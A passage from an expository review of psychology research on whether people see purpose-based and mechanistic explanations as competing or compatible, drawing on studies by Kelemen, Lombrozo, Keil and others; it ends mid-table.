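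In the first experiment, people who had read that scientific theories were poor explanations showed less positive automatic evaluations of science and more positive ones of God. In the second, people who used God as an explanation showed the same pattern. The lower evaluation of science in the first experiment is unsurprising, because participants had just read a criticism of scientific theories. The higher evaluation of God in the first experiment and the lower evaluation of science in the second are better evidence of competition, because the tasks had not praised or criticised those concepts.

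The first experiment also reverses the usual test of discounting, which gets people to accept one explanation and measures whether they endorse the other less. Preston and Epley weakened one explanation and found that people responded more positively to the other. Probability theory predicts this direction of change for beliefs about rival causes. In the earlier example of causes A and B, someone who has seen the effect and then learns that B was absent should become certain of A, because nothing else could have produced the effect. A person who thinks that either science or God must explain the universe could reason the same way when a scientific theory fails.

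But Preston and Epley measured how positively people responded to a word, and this response can change even when their beliefs don't. An atheist might have warm associations with "God" from singing carols as a child. Someone who reads a disappointing account of science might respond more positively to "God" by contrast, without concluding that God made the universe. Preston says the effect appears not to depend on a person's religious background or views. If so, nonbelievers showed it too, which makes it harder to interpret as a change in what people think explains the world.

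To measure endorsement, a researcher would have to name something, such as the origin of life, and ask how likely it is that God explains it. The answer might not reveal much about functions, because "God made it" identifies a maker without specifying what the thing is for. Some believers also think that God works through natural processes, so they could accept a complete scientific account of how life began and still believe that God intended it.

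### How many direct tests exist?

The direct evidence that a mechanistic explanation makes people discount a functional explanation of the same thing is a single study by Heussen, which found the effect only for artifacts. Lombrozo and Gwynne cite no other such study in their 2014 review of the question, and they call Heussen's result "some evidence" that the two kinds of explanation can compete. They left open whether the competition extends to living things or to the inferences people draw about new cases. Their own experiments tested those inferences and found no sign of competition. Neither they nor Heussen tested explanations of human actions.

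## Do people prefer purpose explanations by default?

Experiments on discounting examine people at one moment, just after they have accepted a mechanism. Kelemen, the psychologist who asked children about pointy rocks, has proposed that mechanism and purpose compete throughout life. On her account, young children explain nearly everything by what it is for. They stop giving rocks and rivers purposes as they learn how these form, but the habit never quite disappears. It returns when an adult is in a hurry or loses the knowledge that suppressed it. This competition would be looser than discounting, because a person's general knowledge of nature, rather than a mechanism for the particular thing being explained, would suppress the purpose explanation.

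### Why are rocks pointy?

Kelemen calls the children's habit "promiscuous teleology". Keil held the opposing view, "selective teleology", that even young children reserve purpose explanations for artifacts and the parts of living things. He asked children why plants are green and why an emerald is green. Second graders preferred the functional explanation for the plants and the physical one for the emerald.

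Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, objected to the wording of Keil's functional answer for emeralds, which was that being green "helps there be more of them". People rarely speak of helping things that aren't alive, so the children may have been put off by the phrase rather than by the idea that an emerald's colour has a purpose.

Kelemen therefore used the more neutral "so that". Her participants were 48 children, 16 each from first, second and fourth grade (about seven, eight and ten years old), and 16 undergraduates. She showed them pictures of prehistoric animals, each paired with a picture of a natural object from the animal's surroundings, such as a pointy rock or a grainy sand dune. For every question, she offered a physical answer and a purpose-based one, and people picked whichever made more sense to them or gave their own.

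Kelemen paired a physical explanation for why the rocks were pointy, that bits of stuff had piled up, with one of two purposes. Half the participants heard that being pointy kept animals from sitting on the rocks, and half heard that it let itchy animals scratch themselves on them.

Kelemen ran the experiment twice with different people. The table shows how often each group chose the purpose explanation for the rock, pond, sand dune and stone.

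| Group | First experiment | Second experiment, after a lesson on clouds |
|---|---|---|
| First graders | 71% | 68% |
| Second graders | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth graders | 57% | 44% |
| Adults | 11% | 11% |

The adults did not object to purpose explanations in general. In the first experiment, they chose the purpose 81 percent of the time when the question was about an animal's body and the purpose benefited the animal, as when a long neck lets it grab fish.

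In the first experiment, the youngest children, who were first graders, chose purposes of this kind for animals only 53 percent of the time, which is about chance and lower than their figure for rocks. In the second, a new group of first graders chose them 75 percent of the time for the same items. Kelemen treats the lower figure as an anomaly. She is probably right, but with 16 children in a group, other figures could be off by as much.

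Kelemen added the lesson on clouds because the children might have taken the task for make-believe. She used pictures to explain how the sun turns water into vapour, which rises, cools and forms a cloud of droplets. Then she asked the children to think like scientists. Fourth graders' choices of purpose explanations fell to around chance, but the results of the two experiments did not differ significantly overall.

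A lesson about clouds doesn't explain why a rock is pointy, so this was not a test of discounting. But one of the two answers each child heard was a mechanism for the rock's shape, and the first and second graders mostly picked the purpose anyway. They may still have believed that the rock got its shape because stuff had piled up.

Kelemen traces the habit to infancy. By about age one, babies expect people to act towards goals, and most of the objects around them, such as spoons and diapers, are there because somebody uses them. A child who doesn't know how rocks form may assume that they are there for a purpose too.

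She left open whether the habit reflects a real belief about nature. Children may give a purpose only as a stopgap, when an adult asks something they can't answer. Or they may really think that someone designed the natural world. If so, they would think a river too dirty to drink from was "broken", as a refrigerator can be. In her earlier studies, preschoolers said that mountain peaks were "to climb" and lions were "for walking", even though she had told them they could say a thing wasn't for anything. They also agreed that a tiger is "made for something", rather than that walking is just something it can do.

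Children's own questions are more selective. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) report in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* that other researchers found young children ask what a part is for, such as a long tail, but not what a whole animal is for, such as a kangaroo. That fits the stopgap reading better, since we might expect a child who thought someone had designed kangaroos for a purpose to ask about it.

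### Adults in a hurry

Adults may have outgrown purpose explanations for rocks, or they may still be drawn to them but have learned to reject them. To test this, Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *Human function compunction*, asked adults to judge whether explanations were correct. Some had no time limit, some had to answer fairly quickly, and some very quickly.

People accepted significantly more false purpose explanations under time pressure, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They did not make more mistakes on control statements, which included false physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". So a general tendency to say yes when rushed doesn't explain the extra errors.

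Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, repeated the test with physical scientists, who explicitly reject purposes when they explain natural phenomena. They too accepted more false purpose explanations under time pressure. According to the British Psychological Society, humanities academics showed the same increase in a follow-up. The humanities academics accepted fewer false explanations than college students, and no more than the physical scientists.

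Alzheimer's disease provides a different test because it erodes the causal knowledge adults use to judge explanations. In *Inferring Design*, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) asked patients and healthy adults to choose between explanations, such as whether it rains so that plants and animals have water or because water condenses in clouds. Unlike the healthy adults, the patients preferred purpose explanations across a broad range of cases, much as young children do. Kelemen's account predicts this result, but the disease also damages memory and attention, so a patient may know that rain comes from clouds and still struggle to hold two answers in mind and compare them.

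Researchers have also looked for a preference for purpose explanations in adults with little schooling and in other cultures. Casler and Kelemen (2008) gave the pointy-rocks task to adults from one Romanian Roma community, some with schooling and others with little or no science training. The unschooled adults were more likely to accept purposes for non-living natural things than either their schooled neighbours or American adults. Rottman and colleagues (2017) ran their study in China, reasoning that a universal bias should appear in a society with very different religious and philosophical traditions. Liquin and Lombrozo cite the results as evidence that adults accept false purposes when hurried.

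They also cite a comparison between the United States and a Quechua-speaking region of Peru. Participants in the United States gave purposes for the traits and actions of living things more often, and adults did so more often than children. If a preference for purposes were simply a default that education weakens, we would expect neither difference. People seem to learn some of these purpose explanations, at least for living things.

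### What a hurried error shows

Someone who agrees that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life has made a mistake. Time pressure didn't increase mistakes on the control statements, so it is reasonable to call this a bias towards purpose explanations. But the bias may not come from a belief that nature has purposes.

Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people judge a purpose explanation partly by "structure-function fit", or how well a thing's structure suits its supposed purpose. Fur is badly suited to smelling, so people quickly reject the claim that animals grow fur because they need to smell things. The claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe is also false, but rejecting it takes some thought because oxygen is so well suited to breathing.

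In the last of the five experiments, people were more likely to accept false purposes when the fit was good, with or without time pressure. On this account, people use good fit as a cue to purpose, which is often reliable because a good fit is seldom an accident. When they are in a hurry, they have less time to check whether the cue is wrong.

A control statement like the one about hills doesn't rule this out. Frozen floodwater has little to do with hills, whereas the sun's heat does sustain life. A hurried reader who checks only whether the two halves of a sentence are related would accept the claim about the sun and reject the one about hills, whatever she thinks about purposes. Ruling this out would require false physical explanations that are as tempting as the false purposes, as "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea" might be.

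Even a clear bias towards purposes would not show that mechanisms and purposes compete. Participants in the speeded studies judged one statement at a time. They were not told how the sun produces its heat and then asked whether the heat could also have a purpose. A physicist who hastily accepts the claim about warmth still believes in nuclear fusion. She may not have thought of fusion in time, or she may have thought of it and seen no conflict.

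A researcher could test for competition by having some physicists read about fusion just before judging the claim about the sun, while others read about something unrelated. If those who read about fusion accepted the purpose less often, the mechanism would be displacing it.

Kelemen's account implies a kind of competition, because it holds that knowing mechanisms makes people less likely to accept purposes. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people readily accept purposes. Physical scientists know far more about the sun than humanities academics do, so on this account they should have accepted fewer false purposes, but they did not. School physics, which both groups had, may be enough to reject such claims. But then something else, such as more practice at reading claims critically, may also explain why both groups did better than college students.

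The comparison of Roma adults has the same problem, since people learn many things at school besides mechanisms. Some of the displacement may also be rational. Someone who learns that erosion made a rock pointy has good reason to doubt that its point has a purpose, because erosion shapes a rock the same way whether or not animals want to sit on it. Frost was a good reason to doubt that anyone meant a sharp stone for cutting in the same way.

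### Which question does "why" ask?

The speeded studies count purpose explanations of natural things as errors. Joo, Yousif and Keil argue that choosing a purpose need not be a reasoning error. "Why" is ambiguous, as in Keil's question about birds' wings, and people may pick the purpose because they think that is what the asker wants to know.

Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, tested how adults interpret "why" by adapting Kelemen's questions and adding some about artifacts. One hundred adults in the United States read questions such as "Why is the baking tool full of holes?" and chose whether the asker wanted to know how the holes had formed or what their purpose was. Another hundred saw only the two specific questions and chose the one they would rather have answered. The table shows how often people chose the question about purpose.

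| Kind of thing | What the asker wants to know | What people would rather know |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 95% | 92% |
| Animals | 86% | 75% |
| Non-living natural things | 13% | 20% |

These choices closely match the explanations that adults prefer. Adults favour purposes for animals and artifacts and mechanisms for rocks, and they expect someone who asks "why" about each to want the same kind of explanation.

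In a third experiment, Joo and colleagues gave each person six purpose explanations and six mechanistic ones. For each explanation, people came up with a question that might have prompted it, without using the word "why". A question about purpose scored 1, a "how" question −1 and anything else 0, so the total for each kind of explanation could run from −6 to 6. The average total was 1.42 for purpose explanations and −1.74 for mechanistic ones. People therefore tended to match each kind of explanation to its own kind of question, though far from perfectly.

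If the two kinds of explanation answer different questions, someone who picks a purpose may have no objection to the mechanism and just find the purpose more useful. Joo and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar machine. Someone who learns that it makes coffee can predict what it will do and start using it, but a description of its insides might not help her do either. They suggest that children may like purposes for the same reason. A child who hears that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them learns to connect being pointy with not being sat on, without having to suppose that anyone designed the rock.

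But the questions and explanations could match because adults already believe that tails have purposes and rocks don't, and so expect a question about a tail to be about its purpose. The children in Kelemen's study also differed from adults in their answers about rocks. To explain this difference by ambiguity, we would need to know that children hear "why are the rocks pointy?" as a question about purpose, but the 2020 experiments tested only adults.

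In *Why things happen*, Kelemen and Casler interviewed Mexican-descent mothers over two weeks about the questions their preschoolers had asked. Most of the questions could have been requests for either a cause or a purpose. The parents generally answered with causes, so the children's liking for purpose explanations doesn't seem to come directly from their parents. Listeners at home also appear to interpret questions as being about purpose less often than people who take a survey about animals and tools.

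Ambiguity is an even less natural explanation for the errors people made under time pressure. Kelemen and Rosset's participants judged whether a statement was correct rather than answering a "why" question. Even if they imagined such a question, adults usually take "why" questions about non-living natural things to ask for a mechanism. Joo and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to information about purposes, especially when rushed, but set this preference aside when they consider whether the purpose really explains anything. This would still be a bias towards purposes, but in what people want to know rather than in what they believe about nature.

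In a larger set of experiments with 880 people, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022), in *Understanding "Why"*, found that people endorse an answer that cites a purpose even when the purpose is explicitly not a cause, as long as the answer addresses the question they think the asker has in mind. This suggests that not everyone who endorses a purpose thinks it caused the thing being explained, though Lombrozo and Carey's participants accepted a function as an explanation only if it had a causal role. Someone who endorses a purpose only as useful information isn't making a causal claim that a mechanism could contradict.

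### "How does it work?" and "how did it come to be?"

Whether people prefer purpose explanations also depends on which mechanism they are offered as the alternative. For the long tail of a prehistoric bird called the mononykus, Kelemen's physical explanation was that its feathers were big and stuck out from behind its body. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, classify this as an explanation of how the tail came to be, rather than of how it works. It is a poor explanation of either kind, because a bird's long tail more or less consists of big feathers that stick out behind it.

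Joo and colleagues tested whether people treat constitutive mechanisms (how something works) differently from origin mechanisms (how it came to exist). They showed 100 adults short animations of animals, artifacts and non-living natural things in motion. In one, an owl twisted its neck almost all the way round, and people chose whether they would rather know how the twisting works or how the neck came to exist. People preferred to know how things work in all three categories, though less strongly for non-living natural things.

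Another hundred adults chose which of two explanations was more informative. For the owl, the constitutive explanation was that its neck bones have large openings, so that veins and arteries can slide through without breaking as the neck twists. The origin explanation was that these openings grew larger as the bones grew, and the veins and arteries then grew through them. People again preferred the constitutive explanation for all three kinds of thing, but this time the preference was weakest for artifacts.

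The owl example gives the constitutive answer an advantage, because only that answer mentions twisting. Someone who has just watched an owl turn its head would find it more informative, even if she had no general preference for learning how things work. A fairer comparison would use an origin explanation that also covers twisting, such as how owls evolved necks that can turn so far.

In *Understanding 'How'* (2021), Joo, Yousif and Keil also compared both kinds of mechanism with purposes, and the constitutive mechanisms did better. They think this could reconcile two lines of research that seem to disagree. Psychologists who find that people value mechanisms have often used constitutive ones, such as a pump that pushes cooling liquid through a refrigerator's pipes. Those who find that people prefer purposes have often compared them with origins, like the stuff that piled up on the rock.

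The same difference may have contributed to the disagreement between Keil and Kelemen. Keil's physical explanation for the emerald was that tiny parts mix together to make it green, which comes closer to describing what the stone is made of. Kelemen's physical explanation for the rock described only how stuff had piled up in the past. A child could prefer the physical explanation in Keil's study and the purpose in Kelemen's without having a settled view about whether stones are for something.

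## When do people judge purpose and mechanism compatible?

Someone who reads about the narp can accept both the gene and the butterflies as explanations of its speckles. Whether people accept both explanations in a given case seems to depend on four conditions:

- whether the function helped to bring the feature about
- whether the explanations answer different questions or describe different levels of the same system
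- what kind of thing people are explaining
- whether people use the explanations in different contexts or for different aims

Experiments have directly tested one condition, the causal role of the function. Much of the evidence on the other conditions comes from research on related topics, such as how people argue and what they believe about God.

### When the function helped bring the feature about

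The gopher stories come from five experiments by Lombrozo and Carey, whose results also let us estimate how many people accepted a purpose and a mechanism together. In the first experiment, 36 Harvard undergraduates each read three short stories. In one, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves. The tourists prefer large caves because these echo. As with the gophers, the story has three versions, in which Sally enlarges the caves so that they will echo, because she has noticed that large ones are popular, or by accident.

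The students then read five answers to the question "Why are Sally's caves large?" and marked every answer they thought was true and addressed the question. The answers included a purpose ("Because larger caves produce audible echoes") and a mechanism ("Because Sally enlarged them"). The table shows the results for all the stories, which also covered artifacts and animals.

| How the feature arose | Accepted the purpose | Accepted the mechanism | Accepted both (minimum) |
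|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody planned it for its function | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Somebody chose it because it was popular | 50% | 92% | 42% |
| By accident | 17% | 97% | 14% |

Lombrozo and Carey reported only the rate at which students accepted each explanation, but the two rates set a minimum for how many accepted both. If everyone accepts the mechanism and 86 percent accept the purpose, then 86 percent accept both.

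Every version of a story included a mechanism, so having a mechanism can't explain why people rejected the purpose after an accident. The accidentally enlarged caves also echoed as well as the others. The difference was that their echoes had played no part in making them large.

One result does hint at competition. The students rated how satisfying they found each answer they accepted, on a scale from 1 to 7. The mechanism averaged 6.14 when the feature arose by accident and 5.28 when somebody had planned it. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the mechanism was more satisfying after an accident because there was no reasonable competing explanation. But the effect was not quite statistically significant, and the mechanistic answer in the accident stories included the word "accidentally", which may have made it a fuller explanation. The result also concerns how satisfying people find a mechanism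 when the purpose explanation fails, rather than whether a mechanism makes them doubt a purpose.

"Because Sally enlarged them" is unlikely to compete with a purpose, since it describes something that a person did, usually on purpose. The third experiment comes closer to the narp. One group of 18 students read about a lemur, a fish or a bird with a useful feature that had evolved by natural selection. The lemur, for example, had large eyes that helped it catch bugs in dim light. Seventeen students accepted the purpose (for the lemur, that large eyes are better for catching bugs), and 17 accepted the mechanism (that lemurs with bigger eyes had produced more offspring), so at least 16 accepted both.

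Even this mechanism is easier to reconcile with a purpose than the XP2 gene is, because on Wright's analysis the lemurs' breeding history gives their eyes a function. None of the five experiments paired a purpose with a gene while leaving out how the gene got there.

Details of the mechanism may not matter much as long as the function has a causal role. Lombrozo points out in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) that design and natural selection both support purpose explanations, although they work in completely different ways. On this view, people who learn that a different gene causes the narp's speckles should be just as willing to say that the speckles are for attracting butterflies, but less willing if they learn that the gene spread by chance.

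### When the process fits a pattern

Half of the students rejected the purpose in stories like the one where Sally enlarges her caves because large caves are popular. But the echoes did help to cause the change by making large caves popular. Perhaps the students had lost track of the story.

Lombrozo and Carey's second experiment suggests that they had not. It gave 32 students two stories of this kind, including the one about Fred, the gopher engineer. The students judged whether Fred would probably have decided otherwise if pointy claws didn't damage weed roots. Across the two stories, they recognised the function's causal role 81 percent of the time but accepted the purpose only 53 percent of the time.

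The lemur stories suggest that people will accept a purpose even if nobody intended it. Students accepted the purpose 94 percent of the time after reading that the feature arose by natural selection, and 78 percent of the time after reading that people had bred the animals for it. The difference was not significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people thought a purpose needed a designer.

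Lombrozo and Carey concluded that the process also has to seem general, meaning that it follows a predictable pattern. Natural selection is a familiar way for useful features to arise, whereas a breeder who copies a popular feature without knowing why customers like it is more unusual.

The fourth experiment tested this by making Fred's behaviour predictable. One group of 36 people read only one story of this kind. Another 36 first read two similar stories, in which Fred had given his gophers big appetites and large noses because these sold well, again without knowing why. In the first group, 58 percent accepted the purpose, compared with 81 percent in the second. Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because only 3 of 18 people accepted the purpose after reading three stories about useful accidents.

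Acceptance of the mechanism rose too, from 75 to 97 percent. If people had treated the two explanations as competing, this rise might have limited acceptance of the purpose. But the extra stories also gave people more reason to accept each explanation, which could have hidden a small trade-off.

The fifth experiment looked at why people disagree about the same story. In one example, Carl makes glow-in-the-dark hats because his brightest hats sell well, without realising that joggers buy them to be seen at night. Students decided whether this purpose explained the hats, then rated how plausible it was that Carl would also stock up on yoga books because they were selling, again without realising that joggers were buying them. Students who had accepted the purpose rated the second story 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.50 for those who had rejected it. This fits the idea that people accept a purpose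 when they see a pattern, though only about ten students had rejected the purpose.

Lombrozo and Carey argue that a pattern is needed because explanations are useful for predicting other cases. A forest fire needs both oxygen and something to light it, but people explain the fire by an unattended campfire because campfires make the difference between forests that burn and forests that don't. Similarly, a function is worth citing if it helps us make such predictions. Someone who accepts a mechanism and rejects a purpose may therefore see no conflict between them. She may agree that the function played a part but think it did so in too unusual a way to explain much.

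### Different questions and different levels

Explanations can also be compatible because they cover different things. Keil, in his chapter for Schupbach and Glass, gives the example of a car that sells well because it rarely needs repairs and because it looks stylish. People can accept both explanations and add them together. By contrast, nineteenth-century physicists disagreed about whether light was a wave in an invisible aether or a particle in a vacuum. Both theories described how light travels, and they couldn't both be true.

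The gene and the butterflies are more like the explanations of the car's sales. The gene explains how speckles develop in a plant, and the butterflies explain what speckles do for it. Conflict becomes more likely when people use a purpose to answer a question about mechanism. Suppose someone says that birds have wings because God wanted to make the skies more interesting. Keil notes that the speaker may mean this as a simpler replacement for an evolutionary account of where wings came from. The two explanations would then be rivals, even though one cites a purpose and the other a mechanism.

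People can accept both a purpose and a mechanism as answers to the same question. The students in Lombrozo and Carey's study saw a single "why" question and marked both as addressing it. They may have understood "why" in more than one way, or thought that a complete answer included both.

Explanations can also describe different levels of the same system, and Keil thinks purposes and mechanisms usually work together when they do. We explain how his threshing machine separates grain from straw by describing how each part affects the next. Each part has its own function, and we can explain how it performs that function by dividing it into smaller parts. A function at one level is a step in the mechanism at the level above. For instance, the sieves are for sorting the grain, and this sorting is part of how the machine works.

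Keil reports some evidence that people like explanations with this structure. He and McCarthy gave adults statements about the functions and mechanisms of a thing and its parts. The adults thought an explanation would be easier to learn from if it began with the overall function, then described the parts in causal order, and then did the same one level down. A preference about order is not a judgment of compatibility, but people would probably not want an explanation to begin with a purpose if they thought the rest of it refuted that purpose.

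Keil argues mostly from examples, rather than data, that mechanistic and teleological explanations work together. He suggests that conflict between them may seem common only because it is memorable, just as people overestimate crime rates because crimes are memorable. This is plausible, because a mechanic who knows both what a pump is for and how it works is unremarkable. But no one has counted how often the two kinds of explanation conflict in everyday thought.

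### Artifacts, living things and natural objects

In Lombrozo and Carey's first experiment, the kind of thing being explained had no significant effect on whether students accepted a purpose. Once they knew how a feature had arisen, students were about as willing to accept a purpose for caves and rocks as for cats' ears and satellite dishes. But the experiment was small enough to have missed a modest difference, and a person changed something in every story, which arguably turned even the caves into artifacts.

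The result suggests that the kind of thing matters mainly as a clue to how its features arose. When we see a teapot, we assume that its maker gave it a handle so that people could hold it. We don't assume that the maker had a purpose for an accidental scratch on the same teapot. If we already know how a feature arose, we rely less on what kind of thing it belongs to.

This makes it harder to explain why Heussen found discounting only for artifacts. One possibility is that people who explain an artifact's feature by its function also assume that the maker wanted it, and a mechanism can contradict that assumption. For example, someone who explains a feature of Keil's lens cap this way has to give up the assumption if she learns that the feature was a manufacturing error. Learning how an eyelid grows doesn't contradict any assumption about a maker.

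There are also reasons to expect mechanism and purpose to compete less in explanations of artifacts. Designers can choose a mechanism to suit the purpose, as the draham's weavers may have done, and they can undo their mistakes. In Keil's example, engineers who find that a safer bumper ruins a car's aerodynamics can return to the old bumper and try something else. Evolution can't start a design over in this way, and it often leaves old solutions in place. So a feature that has survived several redesigns of a car is probably there for a reason, while an animal may have a feature that has lost its use. Learning where a feature came from could then cast more doubt on its purpose in an animal than in a car.

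Even a feature that begins as an accident may later gain a purpose. Keil describes how a boat designer might add a bump to a hull by mistake and find that it makes the boat faster. The mistake explains the bump on the first boat. If the designer then puts the same bump on later boats, its effect on speed explains why they have it. Someone who asks why the boats have bumps could reasonably accept both explanations, one for how the bump began and the other for why the designer kept it.

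Whether people see a conflict may therefore depend on how sure they are that the maker wanted the feature. A researcher could test this with the blig, the paintbrush whose bristles are firm because of a pigment, by telling some participants beforehand that the makers wanted firm bristles. If these participants no longer lowered their ratings of the purpose when they learned about the pigment, uncertainty about what the makers wanted would explain the discounting better than a general conflict between mechanisms and purposes.

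Non-living natural things usually have neither a designer nor a history of natural selection, so people have less reason to think a function produced their features. Yet even physicists use functional language about some of them. Keil informally surveyed how physics teachers explain neutrons, which let protons stay together in a nucleus even though protons repel each other. Some physicists spoke of the neutrons' "purpose", more of their "function", and many of their "role".

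These physicists may mean only that neutrons help hold a nucleus together, not that neutrons exist in order to do so. That contribution is a function in Cummins's sense, and it is easy to combine with a mechanism because it is part of the mechanism. If people use "function" in this sense, they can accept that even a geyser has one without contradicting geology.

### Different contexts and aims

Some people use both science and God in the same explanation, although Preston and Epley expected the two to compete as ultimate explanations. Davoodi and Lombrozo describe 358 explanations that people gave in answer to questions such as "Why do we die?" and "Why do natural disasters happen?" Other adults in the United States classified each explanation as religious, scientific, both or neither. About 10 percent of their classifications were "both", ranging from 7 percent for explanations of natural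 disasters to 13 percent for explanations of what happens after we die.

Legare and Visala (2011) classified several ways people can combine religious and scientific ideas. People may apply each to a different thing, for example by explaining what happens to the body biologically and what happens to the soul religiously. They may list both kinds of cause without saying how the two are connected. Or they may describe the connection, such as by saying that God guided evolution. In a 2014 Gallup poll, 31 percent of U.S. adults agreed that humans had developed over millions of years with God guiding the process.

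A person who believes in guided evolution has a clear reason to think purpose and mechanism are compatible, but someone who merely lists both kinds of cause may have no view about how they fit together.

Davoodi and Lombrozo argue that people combine science and religion partly because they tend to see science as better for epistemic goals, such as finding out what is true, and religion as better for other goals, such as giving life meaning or offering comfort. They call this "partial functional differentiation" because the division isn't strict. For example, a believer may use both scripture and biology to work out how humans began, and may interpret a "day" of creation as a very long time so that the two agree.

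People appeal to evidence more often to justify scientific beliefs than religious ones, even when they hold both equally strongly. Context also affects how people explain death. In studies in Madagascar and Spain, children and adults gave more biological or more spiritual accounts depending on which aspect a story emphasised.

This evidence doesn't apply directly to genes and butterflies, because both of those explanations are scientific and nobody needs the one about butterflies for comfort. But people could still have separate uses for them. A plant breeder who wants narps without speckles needs to know about the gene, while a gardener who wants more butterflies needs to know what the speckles attract. If each ignores the other's explanation, it is probably because they have no use for it rather than because they disbelieve it.

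People don't always see two explanations as compatible when the explanations have separate aims, and culture seems to matter. Davoodi and Lombrozo report that adults in Iran tend to see religious values as compatible with valuing science, however religious they are, whereas more religious people in the United States and China tend to value science less. Explanations with separate aims can also be inconsistent. For example, a comforting story about the origin of species and an accurate one may serve different needs and still contradict each other.

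Keil proposes that it also matters whether people are arguing to win or to learn. He and his colleagues asked pairs of adults to argue with one of these goals. Those who argued to win tended to think their own view was definitely true and their opponent's definitely false, while those who argued to learn were more likely to agree that both sides had some truth. In another study, people prepared for an argument that never took place. They prepared to win if they expected an audience and to learn if they expected a private conversation.

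Children also solve problems together less well when they compete. In studies by other researchers, five-year-olds worked in pairs to place animals in a zoo, and each child owned half of it. The children combined their ideas in their solutions when the goal was to find good homes for the animals. When each child's goal was instead to get the most animals on their own side, they came up with worse solutions and tried to discredit each other's.

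These findings are about arguments, and Keil conjectures that they extend to explanations. He suggests that people might develop two partial explanations so that they clash if they want to win, but so that they fit together if they want to learn. An experiment could ask people to prepare to defend either the gene explanation or the butterfly explanation, in public or in private, and then ask whether both could be correct. If Keil is right, people preparing to speak in public would say yes less often.

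### Holding both without noticing a conflict

People can also hold two explanations because they have never compared them. Keil describes how educated adults often explain winter by saying that the Earth is farther from the sun. Yet when asked what season it is in Australia during a North American winter, they immediately say summer. Many then gasp, realising that distance from the sun can't explain why one half of the planet is warm while the other is cold.

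Before that moment, these adults held both beliefs but hadn't judged them to be compatible. Keil suggests that such conflicts go unnoticed partly because people's explanations are less complete than they think. Most people believe they could explain how a zipper works until somebody asks them to. When two explanations are this sketchy, neither may contain the detail that would contradict the other. People may also use the two explanations in such different situations that they never think of both at once. The same person might say that a parka warms her up in winter and that a foam box keeps drinks cool in summer, without realising that both work by slowing the flow of heat.

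People may also hold two conflicting theories even though they know which one is correct. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, asked 134 undergraduates to judge as quickly as possible whether each of 400 statements was true. Half the statements were about life and half about matter. Scientists count something as alive if it has a metabolism, but as children, people form an intuitive theory that things are alive if they move by themselves. The two theories classify crocodiles and tables the same way but grass and fire differently. The table shows the students' results for some of these statements.

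| Statement | Correct answer | Students who were right | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodiles are alive | True | 100% | 745 ms |
| Grass is alive | True | 88% | 824 ms |
| Tables are alive | False | 100% | 903 ms |
| Fire is alive | False | 77% | 1,191 ms |

Across both topics, students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. The difficulty seems to come mostly from a competing intuitive theory rather than from how often words like "crocodile" and "alive" appear together. Shtulman and Legare measured how often each pair of words occurred in the same published documents. They also asked students whether the things in the statements had features that matter to the intuitive theories, which for life were moving on their own, having goals and sensing their surroundings. Both measures helped to predict the students' speed and accuracy, but the feature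 ratings explained three to five times as much of the variation.

A student who correctly answers that fire isn't alive, but takes longer to do so because of a competing theory, has rejected that theory rather than judged the two compatible. Shtulman and Legare distinguish this from reconciling two explanations, for example by treating evolution as the immediate cause of a trait and God as the distant one. They suspect that people may not often reconcile explanations, because it requires them to reflect on their own explanations.

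We shouldn't expect the same conflict between the gene and butterfly explanations of the narp, though, because they don't contradict each other the way the two theories of life do about fire.

The students in Lombrozo and Carey's study saw the purpose and the mechanism on the same page, so they had a chance to notice any conflict. But nobody asked them whether accepting one answer was a reason to doubt the other, so some may have judged each answer without comparing the two.

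## How do the two kinds of explanation steer generalization to new cases?

Someone who accepts both the gene and the butterflies as explanations of a narp's speckles may still rely on only one when she meets a new plant. Suppose she learns that a narp's speckles are very dense and wonders whether another speckled plant has dense speckles too. She might think this likely if the other plant has the same gene, or if its speckles attract the same butterflies. Psychologists call this inference from a known case to a new one generalization. If mechanisms and purposes compete when people generalize, people who rely more on shared mechanisms should rely less on shared purposes.

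### Explaining a property and extending it

In 1994, the psychologist Steven Sloman showed that people extend a property to a new case more readily when the same explanation would cover both cases. As Lombrozo and Gwynne describe, he told people that many secretaries have a hard time financing a house and asked how likely it was that many furniture movers do too. A modest income would explain both. He also told people that many secretaries have bad backs and asked about furniture movers' backs. The explanations differ, since secretaries sit all day and furniture movers lift furniture, and people thought the claim about furniture movers less probable.

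Bob Rehder found something similar in 2006 with an invented insect, the kehoe ant. Some people learned that kehoe ants cannot move in cold weather because their blood is thick. They expected other ants with thick blood to have the same problem, and hardly considered how many other features those ants shared with kehoe ants.

How people generalize also depends on the kind of explanation they give. *When and How Children Use Explanations to Guide Generalizations*, by Vasilyeva, Ruggeri and Lombrozo, describes a 2013 study that asked adults what else might contain a substance found in ducks. People who suggested that ducks got it from their food tended to expect it in animals linked to ducks ecologically, such as their predators, while those who suggested that it protects ducks from the cold tended to expect it in other birds.

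In all three studies, people who explained a property differently also believed different things about its causes. Some of Rehder's participants knew about the thick blood and others didn't, and this knowledge could have guided their judgments even if they never thought of it as an explanation. Lombrozo and Gwynne told everyone about both the mechanism and the function, so only the explanation varied.

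### Same facts, different explanations

In Lombrozo and Gwynne's first experiment, 252 adults in the United States each read about one invented living thing or artifact and explained one of its features in a sentence. They then read about two more items with the same feature. Narps, for example, have speckles because of the XP2 gene, and the speckles attract butterflies. Tomas have speckles because of the same gene, but theirs are for camouflage. Laks have speckles that attract butterflies, but because of a different gene, YZL.

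People then learned something new about the narp's speckles, such as that they are very dense, and rated how likely the toma's or the lak's speckles were to be dense too, from 1 (very unlikely) to 9 (very likely). Each person made three such ratings for each new item, and Lombrozo and Gwynne averaged them.

Everyone gave at least one kind of explanation and only 32 people gave both, so we can compare those who gave only a mechanism with those who gave only a function.

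| Explanation given | Number of people | Rating for shared mechanism | Rating for shared function |
|---|---|---|---|
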